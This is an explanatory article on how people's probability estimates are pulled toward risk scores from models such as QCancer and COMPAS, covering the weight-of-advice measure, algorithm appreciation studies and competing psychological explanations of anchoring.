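# Anchoring on algorithmic advice: how a model's risk score changes a person's own probability estimate

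## What does it mean for a person's estimate to be anchored on a model's score?

Anchoring occurs when a number a person has just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Psychologists have studied it since at least the early 1970s, often with numbers that had nothing to do with the question. In anchoring on algorithmic advice, the number is a computer model's estimate of the answer, such as the chance that a patient has cancer or that a defendant will reoffend.

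In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 family doctors in England read descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms could point to bowel cancer. For each patient, the doctor estimated how many out of 100 people with the same symptoms and risk factors were likely to have the disease. The doctor then saw the description again with a figure from QCancer, a calculator that uses a patient's age, habits, medical history and symptoms to estimate the probability that they currently have an undiagnosed cancer. The doctor was also shown their first estimate and invited to revise it.

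One of the practice patients had a calculated risk of 40%. Suppose a doctor reads that patient's description and gives an initial estimate of 20%. She then sees the 40% and gives a final estimate of 30%. The 40% is the risk score, meaning a model's stated probability that an event will happen or that a condition is present. The gap is the risk score minus the initial estimate, which here is plus 20 percentage points. If she had started at 60%, the gap would have been minus 20 percentage points.

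A person who sees a model's score of 40 and estimates 30 has anchored on the score to the extent that her estimate depends on having seen 40. If she would have typed 15 had the screen shown 10, the score partly determined her estimate.

### A number from a wheel and a number from a model

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, and were then asked about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the wheel's number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

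Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, as quoted in the blog post *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011), adds that the two psychologists had built the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. (The book calls the 25% and 45% figures averages, but the original article gives them as medians.) The answers therefore differed by 20 percentage points when the wheel numbers differed by 55, or a little over a third of a percentage point for each point on the wheel.

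The result is easy to interpret because the wheel gives no information about the United Nations. Its number should not affect people's estimates, so any difference between the two groups is error. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are shown and adjust too little. A later paper, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, disputes this explanation.

QCancer's developers derived its risk score from a study of 2.5 million patients in the UK, so a doctor who ignored the score entirely would be discarding evidence. The doctor may be right to move some way toward it, so movement alone doesn't prove a mistake, and psychologists still disagree about whether the pull is a bias at all. Whether the doctor was right to stop at 30% depends on how good the calculator is and on what the doctor knows that the calculator leaves out.

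In practice the two kinds of influence can mix. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information to people either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Across four experiments, people gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their final judgments. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told people that the advice was useless. People's estimates moved toward it anyway, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for deliberate use of the advice. So when the doctor goes from 20 to 30, part of the change may reflect her considered opinion of the calculator and part may be a shift that any number on the screen would have caused, and we can't tell from her final estimate how large each part is.

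### Base rate, odds and calibration

Judging whether an estimate moved well requires some vocabulary from probability, and Tversky and Kahneman's article happens to illustrate most of it.

The base rate is how often something occurs in the relevant group as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman told participants that short personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Without a sketch, participants correctly put the chance that a given person was an engineer at 70%. When given a sketch written to contain nothing relevant, they said 50%, whether the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. For the doctor, the base rate is the frequency of bowel cancer among all the practice's patients. The calculator's 40% is the frequency among only those patients who share this patient's symptoms and risk factors.

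The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, because 80 divided by 20 is 4. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 40% is 2 to 3. Doubling a probability from 20% to 40% therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, while doubling it from 40% to 80% multiplies them by 6. Odds are convenient because new evidence multiplies them. In the engineers example, moving from the group with 30 engineers to the group with 70 should multiply the odds that any one sketch describes an engineer by 5.44, whatever the sketch contains.

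A source is calibrated if events it gives an x% probability happen x% of the time. If QCancer is calibrated, 40% of the patients it scores at 40% have the disease. People are often badly calibrated. In one of the tests that Tversky and Kahneman describe, events that participants gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time.

Calibration is easy to confuse with the ability to tell cases apart. Half of the doctors read that the calculator distinguished patients with cancer from patients without it about 90% of the time, meaning that it gave the patients with cancer the higher risk. That figure measures the ability to tell cases apart, not calibration. A model that gave every patient the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor decide which patient to worry about.

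### How researchers measure the movement

The doctors' study uses a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, which goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The "judge" is whoever makes the estimate, not a court judge. The "advisor" can be another person or a piece of software. The judge makes an initial estimate alone, sees the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.

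In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a companion paper on the same doctors, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) explain that doctors who wanted to keep their first answer had to type it in again. Otherwise, some might have left the old number in place out of laziness, and the researchers would have counted that as a decision.

People can also change their answer when they reconsider a problem without advice. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) had students estimate the flying distance between European capitals twice. Two groups saw an earlier participant's estimate before answering again, and a control group did not. Many studies have no such control group, so the change they measure from first to final estimate combines the effect of the advice with any change that would have happened without it.

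The alternative is to show the person the case and the score together and ask for a single estimate. The wheel experiment had this form. Its participants gave no initial estimate, so we can't calculate how far any individual's estimate moved, and the evidence of anchoring is a difference between groups that saw different numbers. A researcher can do the same with risk scores by showing one group of doctors 40% and another group 10% or no score.

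Showing the score first is closer to ordinary medical practice, where, as Pálfi and colleagues point out, doctors don't have to write down a probability before opening the calculator. They expected doctors who made no explicit first estimate to end up closer to the score, because a number that people have committed to is itself an anchor. Their study did not test this. They also saw a possible distortion in the opposite direction, because doctors who knew that someone could compare their first answer with the calculator's may have felt pressure to agree with it. The judge-advisor design measures precisely how far each person moves, but it makes the task slightly artificial.

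### The weight of advice

The usual measure of that movement is the weight of advice, which Pálfi and colleagues trace to experiments that Harvey and Fischer published in 1997. It is the share of the gap that the person closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (risk score − initial estimate)

The doctor who starts at 20%, sees a score of 40% and ends at 30% has moved her estimate by 30 − 20 = 10 points. The score was 40 − 20 = 20 points from her first estimate, so the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, which means she moved halfway to the score.

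Now suppose she sees the same 40% but ends at 15%. The top becomes 15 − 20 = −5, the bottom is still 20, and the weight is −0.25. A negative weight means the person moved away from the score, here by a quarter of the gap. A weight above 1 means the person went past the score.

The weight is undefined when the initial estimate equals the score, because the formula divides by the gap between them, which is then zero. This is true even if the person later changes the estimate. Researchers drop these cases and often clip the remaining weights to the range from 0 to 1, so negative weights become 0 and weights above 1 become 1.

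| Initial estimate | Risk score | Final estimate | Weight of advice | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 45% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 40% | 15% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 45% | undefined | dropped |

In the doctors' study, Pálfi and colleagues dropped 215 of 3,140 responses because the doctor's first answer already matched the calculator's, and clipped another 106. These are small shares, but clipping can hide the direction in which a doctor moved. After clipping, the doctor who moved from 20% to 15% looks the same as one who did not move. If she and the doctor who ended at 30% were the whole sample, clipping would raise their average weight from 0.125 to 0.25.

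Dropping the cases where the weight of advice is undefined also loses information. A doctor who estimates 40%, sees a model score of 40% and goes up to 45% may have taken the agreement as extra support.

Small gaps between a doctor's first estimate and the model's score also cause problems. If a doctor starts at 20% and the score is 21%, a final estimate of 25% gives a weight of 5. And because the doctors entered and saw only whole numbers, a doctor who started one point from the score couldn't move partway toward it.

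How much clipping and the minimum gap matter varies with the data. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They received advice that the researchers had written beforehand and labelled as coming from one of two AI systems or from a human expert. The average weights for the two AI systems were 0.38 and 0.41 with or without clipping, and raising the minimum gap to ten units hardly changed them.

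The method of averaging made a much larger difference. Liu and Sinchaisri also fitted a single weight to all the forecasts at once by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to a set of points. This gave a weight of 0.65 for the system presented as the city's own, compared with 0.38 when they averaged the individual weights. Least squares counts each forecast in proportion to the square of its gap. If one person ignores a score 2 points away and another closes 70% of a 40-point gap, the plain average of their weights is 0.35, but least squares gives almost exactly 0.70 because the second gap counts 400 times as much. Two studies that use different methods can therefore report quite different weights for much the same behaviour.

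In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) argue that such ratios are simple to compute but have several measurement problems. They propose estimating the weights with a regression that allows for differences between people. The simple ratio is still common.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Anchoring differs from two better-known problems with machine advice. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, as when a doctor sends home a patient who has cancer because a calculator showed a 1% risk. Algorithm aversion is avoiding a machine's output, typically after seeing the machine make a mistake, even if the machine is more accurate on average than the person.

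The weight of advice alone can't identify automation bias or distrust of calculators. A doctor who adopts the calculator's score (a weight of 1) has shown automation bias only if the score was wrong. A doctor who keeps their original estimate (a weight of 0) may distrust calculators, or may have noticed something about the patient that the calculator doesn't take into account.

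## How far do people move toward the score?

Many US state courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In two online experiments published in 2019, researchers tested how its scores affect lay people's predictions. For the first, they recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants all read short profiles of the same 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which listed each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. They rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years.

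A third of the participants saw only the profiles. Another third also saw each defendant's real COMPAS score. The rest saw the score and a warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had recommended the warning's wording. The yes-or-no predictions were right 54.2% of the time without the score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference. People would have done better by following COMPAS, which was right 65% of the time on its own.

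The researchers then repeated the task with false scores. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by 3 points and another saw it raised by 3, with limits at 0 and 10, so the scores shown to the two groups differed by up to 6 points. The low-score group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, while the high-score group rated the same defendants at 5.96.

Those averages differ by 2.08 points. The two false scores shown for any defendant differed by at most 6 points, so people's ratings moved by at least a third of a point for each point of difference in the score, roughly the same as for the wheel of fortune. The researchers report an average movement of 57% over the 40 defendants. That is hard to reconcile with the group averages unless most of the defendants had real scores near the ends of the scale, where the limits brought the two false scores closer together.

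The real scores may have had an effect that the first experiment couldn't detect. Average accuracy can stay the same if the score moves one person from a right answer to a wrong one and another from wrong to right. Real scores also tend to resemble what people would have said anyway, because COMPAS scores and participants' answers both depend on things like a long criminal record. A person who would have said 7 and sees a 7 has no reason to change their answer, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it came from the score or from the profile.

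With the false scores, both groups read identical profiles and only the score differed, so the score must account for the difference in ratings, apart from chance differences between the people in each group. As with the doctors and QCancer, part of that difference may be due to ordinary trust in the tool. Some participants said afterwards that they had used the score as a starting point, and others said they had used it to check a view they had already formed.

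### Estimating before or after seeing the score

COMPAS scores are ratings, but Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked for probabilities in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They recruited 531 people, also through Mechanical Turk, and showed each of them 40 offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to give the probability of re-arrest within three years of release, and separately predicted whether the offender had been re-arrested. The researchers trained the model that produced the risk scores on the state's records, told participants that it was well calibrated, and explained what that meant.

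For the first 14 offenders, participants saw no risk score and learned the outcome after each answer. For the next 25, they saw scores but no longer learned the outcomes. In this second part, 260 people saw the score together with the offender's description. The other 271 first answered from the description alone, then saw the score and could revise their answers.

The people who estimated before seeing the score started an average of 18.8 percentage points from it and ended 13.3 points from it. Their average weight of advice was 0.37, excluding cases where the initial gap was 5 points or less. The people who saw the score first ended 16.1 points from it. Estimating first therefore left people closer to the score, the opposite of what Pálfi and colleagues had expected for their doctors.

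Fogliato and colleagues concluded from this that participants "do not anchor" on the score. They were using the word in a narrower sense than usual. By anchoring they meant an extra pull from seeing the score before forming a view, and they would have counted it as present only if the score-first group had ended closer to the score. In the broader sense, both groups anchored. The score-first group's estimates were 2.7 points closer to the model than the unaided estimates of the other group, and the estimate-first group moved 5.5 points closer when they revised. (The unaided estimates were not entirely free of influence, since those people had already seen the model's scores for earlier offenders.)

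It isn't clear why estimating first increased the movement. People in that group reported revising their probabilities for 59% of offenders, compared with 36% in the score-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down a first answer made participants more aware of the score's influence. Being asked to answer again may also have seemed like a hint to change their answer. Neither explanation has much to do with how a judge would read a case file. The participants also worked fast, with a median time of 10 seconds per offender. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check, so the 531 participants were at least the more careful ones.

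### Probabilities move more than yes-or-no answers

After seeing the score, the estimate-first group often changed their probability estimates for offenders substantially, but they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions. The share of their yes-or-no predictions that matched the one implied by the model's score rose from 61.7% to 65.4%.

Part of the reason is that an estimate can move toward the score without crossing 50%. Someone who starts at 70%, sees a score of 40% and closes 37% of the gap ends at about 59%. The estimate has moved 11 points, but the person still thinks re-arrest is more likely than not. A study that recorded only the yes-or-no answer would find no effect. This may also help to explain the results of the first COMPAS experiment, which compared the accuracy of yes-or-no answers.

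People's predictions also didn't always match their probability estimates. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so the best strategy was to predict re-arrest whenever their own estimate was above 50% and no re-arrest whenever it was below. Only 172 of the 531 participants did this every time. When people put the probability below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest 26% of the time, and 44% of the time when their estimate was between 40% and 49%. When they put it above 50%, they predicted no re-arrest 9% of the time. Most participants had no fixed cut-off. They might, for example, predict re-arrest for one offender at 35% and no re-arrest for another at 45%.

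Researchers who turn probabilities into predictions by applying a 50% cut-off can therefore misjudge what people would have predicted. In this study, the cut-off would have given a false positive rate (the share of people without a re-arrest for whom participants predicted one) of 40.8%, while participants' actual predictions had a rate of 49.2%. Participants saw the model's probability but never an explicit "yes" or "no", and they might have switched more often if the screen had shown one.

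Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between people who saw the score first and people who estimated first. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. They compared the participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's prediction and the model's, and picks the one with the better expected payoff in each case. People can fall short of this ideal by following the model too often or too rarely, which the researchers call reliance loss, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, which the researchers call discrimination loss.

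To separate these, they imagine a decision-maker who must follow the model exactly as often as the real participants did, but who chooses the best cases in which to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that always following the better of the two sources earns $3.00 and that the ideal decision-maker earns $4.00, so that choosing well between the sources is worth up to $1.00. The restricted decision-maker earns $3.80 and real participants earn $2.90. Then:

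reliance loss = (4.00 − 3.80) ÷ 1.00 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (3.80 − 2.90) ÷ 1.00 = 0.9

These participants would have followed the model about as often as they should have, but they would have lost most of their money by following it for the wrong offenders.

In the Pennsylvania data, Guo and colleagues found that people who estimated first had a lower reliance loss for both probabilities and yes-or-no predictions, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Estimating first seems to have brought people closer to the right overall amount of reliance without helping them notice when the model was better than they were. The reanalysis also fits the finding that people's probabilities were better with the score than without it, while their yes-or-no predictions were about as good either way. The method suits the yes-or-no task better, because it treats each decision as a choice between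 one's own answer and the model's. People who give probabilities can also choose a number in between, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge their framework doesn't cover.

### The same number from a person or an algorithm

How far people move also depends on who they think produced the number. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then read an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, attributed either to an algorithm or to the average participant in an earlier study. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the other people. The difference persisted when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked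 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

Most of these tasks did not involve probability, but one experiment included three probability forecasts. For example, participants estimated the chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and then saw advice of 20%. The 301 lay participants gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The 70 US national security professionals gave the advice little weight under either label, and their final forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants' when the advice had the algorithm label.

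Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found a similar preference in three experiments in which 1,500 people counted the people in photographs of crowds. The advice was labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, people gave advice labelled as algorithmic 0.11 more weight for easy photographs, and the difference was 0.04 larger for hard ones. Logg and colleagues had found no link between the weight people gave to advice and how difficult they thought the task was, but they had not varied the difficulty itself. In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues sometimes gave advice that was twice the true number. People gave this advice less weight, and the drop was larger when they thought it came from an algorithm.

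*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test to a doctor reading a risk score. The participants were 283 clinicians who worked in palliative care, mostly doctors and nurses in the UK. Each clinician read five summaries of real patients with advanced cancer and estimated the probability that the patient would survive two more weeks. They then saw a second estimate of 50%, 75% or 90% and gave a final estimate of their own. The second estimates all came from PiPS-B14, a statistical tool for predicting survival. Half of the clinicians were told this, and that the tool was about as accurate as a doctor or nurse. The others were told that the second estimates came from a colleague, a nurse if they were doctors and a doctor if they were not.

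Clinicians who thought they were seeing the tool's estimate gave it an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.31 among those who thought they were seeing a colleague's. The difference was 0.12 in the statistical model (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18). Doctors gave both sources less weight than nurses did.

| Task | Participants | Algorithm label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph (Logg and colleagues) | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
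| Chart position of songs (Logg and colleagues) | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Attraction between strangers (Logg and colleagues) | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Two-week survival (Bruun and colleagues) | 283 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The effect of the label is similar across these tasks, between 0.12 and 0.16, so people treat a number differently depending on its source. A purely mechanical pull toward the number would not explain this difference. When the number was labeled as coming from a human, people still closed a fifth to a third of the gap.

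The overall results of the palliative care trial also provide a rough check on the weight of advice. The advice averaged 76% across the five patients, and the clinicians' average estimate rose from 64.9% to 69.2%. This rise covered 38% of the distance to the average advice, very close to their average individual weight of 0.37. (One line of the article calls the advice a probability of death, but this agreement makes sense only if it was a probability of survival.) The family doctors who used QCancer moved further, with an average weight of 0.54, though they were judging a different disease with a different tool.

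### Pathologists and time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with help from an AI model, which showed its own percentage, the cells it had detected and some example images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

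These figures are percentages of cells, not probabilities. A pathologist's estimate of 30% means that 30 of every 100 cells in the image are tumour cells, which someone can check by counting. When a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of cancer, that patient's outcome can't confirm or refute the estimate. The study is evidence of how far experts move toward a model's number, but they may move more or less when the number is a risk.

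The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. With its help, the experts' average error still fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

To measure how far the experts moved, Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version of the weight of advice:

normalised reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − initial|)

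The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping. When the final estimate lies between the initial one and the AI's, the result equals the ordinary weight of advice. In other cases it can be misleading, as some of the earlier examples of the doctor show.

| Initial estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised reliance |
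|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 45% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 40% | 15% | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 40% | 45% | undefined | 0.5 |

An expert who moves away from the AI, from 20% to 15%, still gets a positive reliance of 0.17. An expert who first agreed with the AI and then moved away from it gets 0.5. The study's average of 0.51 suggests that the experts moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, but it includes an unknown number of cases in which they moved away. It may also include chance variation between two readings of the same image, since no group judged the images twice without the AI.

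Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, which predicts each final estimate from the expert's own first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + a × initial estimate + b × AI's estimate

Across all the images, the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate (a) was 0.55 and the weight on the AI (b) was 0.44. With the countdown, the expert's weight fell from 0.57 to 0.50 and the AI's rose from 0.41 to 0.48, so the AI counted for almost as much as the expert's own estimate. Normalised reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

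Reading these weights as shares of influence is risky when the person and the model have seen the same evidence. Both tend to give a high estimate for an image full of tumour cells, for example. If the expert and the AI always gave identical estimates, the regression could not separate their influence. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called multicollinearity.

Another problem is that, even with a very large sample, the AI's estimate can help predict an expert's second answer without having influenced it. An expert might ignore the AI completely and judge each image afresh in the second round. If she then picks up some of the information that her first estimate missed but the AI's estimate contains, the regression gives the AI a positive weight.

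This weight can be large. Suppose that the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across images. Suppose also that the expert's first estimate, her second estimate and the AI's estimate each miss the truth by independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The regression would then give her first estimate and the AI the same weight:

25² ÷ (2 × 25² + 15²) = 625 ÷ 1,475 ≈ 0.42

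The AI had no influence on this imaginary expert, but the regression still gives it a weight close to the 0.44 in the real study. Real experts probably repeat some of their mistakes, which lowers the figure. If the errors in her two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the AI's weight would fall to 0.21. The real experts' errors shrank when they had the AI, which suggests that it influenced them. But the regression alone can't separate that influence from the effect of a second look at the same cells. The experiment with false COMPAS scores avoids this problem because the researchers changed the score and kept the evidence the same.

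The comparison between hurried and unhurried judgements has the same problem. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, and a regression gives less weight to a less accurate first estimate, however much the AI influenced the final one. Time pressure may well have made the experts rely more on the AI, but the change from 0.41 to 0.48 probably isn't an accurate measure of how much more.

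The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognised good advice. But the cases where the AI was closer include many where the expert's first estimate was far off, and the experts might have corrected some of those on a second look without any advice.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Normalised reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, or 0.18 from the bottom to the top. The national security professionals were also reluctant to take advice, but in the palliative care trial, clinicians with at least 15 years of experience gave the advice about as much weight as the others did.

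Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. Experts made this switch from right to wrong in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%. The share was the same with and without the countdown, but the errors were larger with it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

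The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among the cases where a wrong AI could have overturned a correct judgement. In another 29 cases, the AI was right and the expert corrected an earlier mistake. So although the experts' percentages became more accurate on average, more of their judgements crossed the threshold from right to wrong with the AI than from wrong to right.

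## Why does a number pull a person's estimate toward it?

A doctor who would estimate a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 15% without a calculator might say 25% after seeing a score of 40%. Psychologists have several explanations for this pull, known as anchoring, and under some of them it is not a mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the pull to insufficient adjustment, meaning that a doctor who sees a risk score of 40% starts there and doesn't come down far enough. Epley and Gilovich later described adjustment as a loop in which a person checks whether a number seems plausible, changes it a little if it doesn't, and checks again. If the doctor finds anything from 5% to 25% plausible, she comes down from 40% and stops at 25%. If the score had been 1%, she would have gone up and stopped at 5%.

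Another explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. When the doctor considers whether the risk could be 40%, she thinks of reasons why it might be, such as the patient's age or weight loss. Those reasons are still on her mind when she makes her own estimate. Her opinion of the patient's risk has changed, but only because she thought of one side of the case.

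Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that the number changes how people use the response scale. Next to 40%, a figure of 15% looks small, perhaps too small for symptoms that worry the doctor, so she writes 25% to express the same degree of worry. On this account, her opinion of the patient hasn't changed, so her decision about whether to refer the patient to a specialist shouldn't change either.

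The remaining possibility is ordinary learning. The calculator uses data that the doctor doesn't have, so she treats its score as evidence and revises her estimate.

| Explanation | If she knows the number is random | If she has more time |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | It still pulls her estimate | The pull weakens |
| Selective recall | It still pulls her estimate | No clear prediction |
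| Shift in the response scale | It still pulls her estimate, but not her decision | No clear prediction |
| Learning | No pull | Depends on what else she notices |

The explanations can all be partly true, and many results fit more than one. The participants who judged offenders in Pennsylvania changed their percentages much more than their yes-or-no predictions. The score could have changed only how they used the percentage scale, or it could have changed their opinions without moving them across 50%.

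### Anchoring on one's own estimate

Insufficient adjustment can also reduce the score's influence. A doctor who has already written down 20% may start from that number and move too little toward the score. Pálfi and colleagues list this among the reasons people tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion.

"Anchoring" can mean either moving too far toward the score or staying too close to one's own first estimate. Suppose a doctor starts at 20%, sees a score of 40% and ends at 30%. One could say that she anchored on the score if the evidence justified 25%, or on her first estimate if it justified 35%. Her final estimate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a standard for the right answer.

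*The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes two other explanations for why people stick to their first estimates. One is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. The doctor, for example, knows why she said 20% but sees only a number from the calculator. The other is that people wrongly believe their own judgement is better. According to Treffenstädt, studies that could compare these explanations with anchoring found more support for these two.

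People may give other people's advice some extra weight out of politeness. Harvey and Fischer suggested that people take at least a little of any advice because an advisor they ignore may not help again. People have no such reason to follow an algorithm, yet in the experiments with labels they moved their estimates further when they thought the advice came from one.

### Numbers that people know to be useless

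A number can pull people's estimates toward it even when they know it is random, so anchoring is not only learning. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested this with experienced legal professionals, who read a demand for a particular sentence and then chose one themselves. Their sentences moved toward the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when the researchers told them it was random, and when they had produced it by throwing dice, and experience did not reduce the effect.

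In a further experiment, participants thought of incriminating arguments more readily after a high demand than after a low one, which supported selective recall. But Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate one of the key results behind this explanation, and Bahník (2021) reported that anchors do not bring to mind examples associated with their value. The effect of random numbers is also less reliable than the dice experiment suggests, because a few later studies that drew the number in a visibly random way found no anchoring.

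People who are told that a number is useless may not believe it. Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), told participants that some of the advice they received consisted of random numbers from a computer and had no validity. They still gave it some weight, partly because they misjudged its validity. The rest of the explanation was selective recall and a tendency to look for evidence that the number was right.

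Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, separated the deliberate use of advice from the pull that remains when people don't deliberately use it. In their four experiments, this remaining pull did not depend on how good the advice was. That could explain why the same person gives bad advice too much weight and good advice too little. To illustrate with invented figures, if any number pulls people a tenth of the way toward it, and people deliberately add half the weight the source deserves, useless advice gets a weight of 0.1 when it deserves 0, while advice that deserves 0.6 gets only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

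Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information as advice or as an arbitrary anchor and asked people how confident they were. Confidence was related to how far people had moved toward the number when it was advice, but not when it was an arbitrary anchor, even though their estimates had moved then too. Hütter and Fiedler infer that people did not consider the anchors informative. If so, learning from them can't explain the movement.

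In these experiments, a number pulled people's estimates more when it concerned the item they were judging. Telling a doctor that a patient's risk of cancer is 40% should therefore pull the doctor's estimate of that risk more than saying that 40% of patients miss appointments. Whether the advice came from a person or a computer made no difference, unlike in the experiments by Logg, Bogert, Bruun and their colleagues, so the preference for algorithms is not universal.

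People may also fail to use what they know about where a number came from. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, participants estimated health risks, such as the chance that a person with a drug addiction has HIV. They saw an expert's figure and read how the expert had drawn the sample behind it. A sample that includes too many people with HIV, for example, will make the risk look too high. Participants' estimates followed the expert's figure whether the sample was valid or seriously biased, even when they believed the advice was invalid, and even after the researchers had fully explained what was wrong with it. Doctors are in a similar position when they know that a risk calculator was built on data from quite different patients but can't work out what the score would otherwise have been.

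### Does more time weaken the pull?

If people start at the number and stop adjusting away from it too soon, those in a hurry should end closer to it. The pathologists seemed to give the AI more weight under a countdown, which fits this explanation, although that comparison had other problems.

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 898 people that tested whether time pressure strengthens anchoring, as the model predicts. None of the experiments showed an effect. The pooled correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), and the researchers concluded that the current version of the model is wrong.

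Two of the experiments provide little evidence about this because they produced no ordinary anchoring for time pressure to strengthen. In one, 60 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid, and the anchor had no detectable effect. In the other, 290 people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line that showed the anchor. They adjusted too far away from the anchor, so high anchors led to lower estimates. The researchers had told them which side of the anchor the true distance was on, which may have encouraged this. A risk score comes with no such hint, and the Pennsylvania participants moved toward the score even though they answered in a similar way, on a slider.

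Another experiment did produce strong anchoring, but its time limit seems to have made people answer fewer questions rather than answer faster. The 180 participants estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing half or twice the true figure. About half of them had two minutes for 30 rivers, and most of that group finished only 12 to 17, in a median time of 124 seconds, or roughly 7 to 10 seconds per river. The others took a median of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river.

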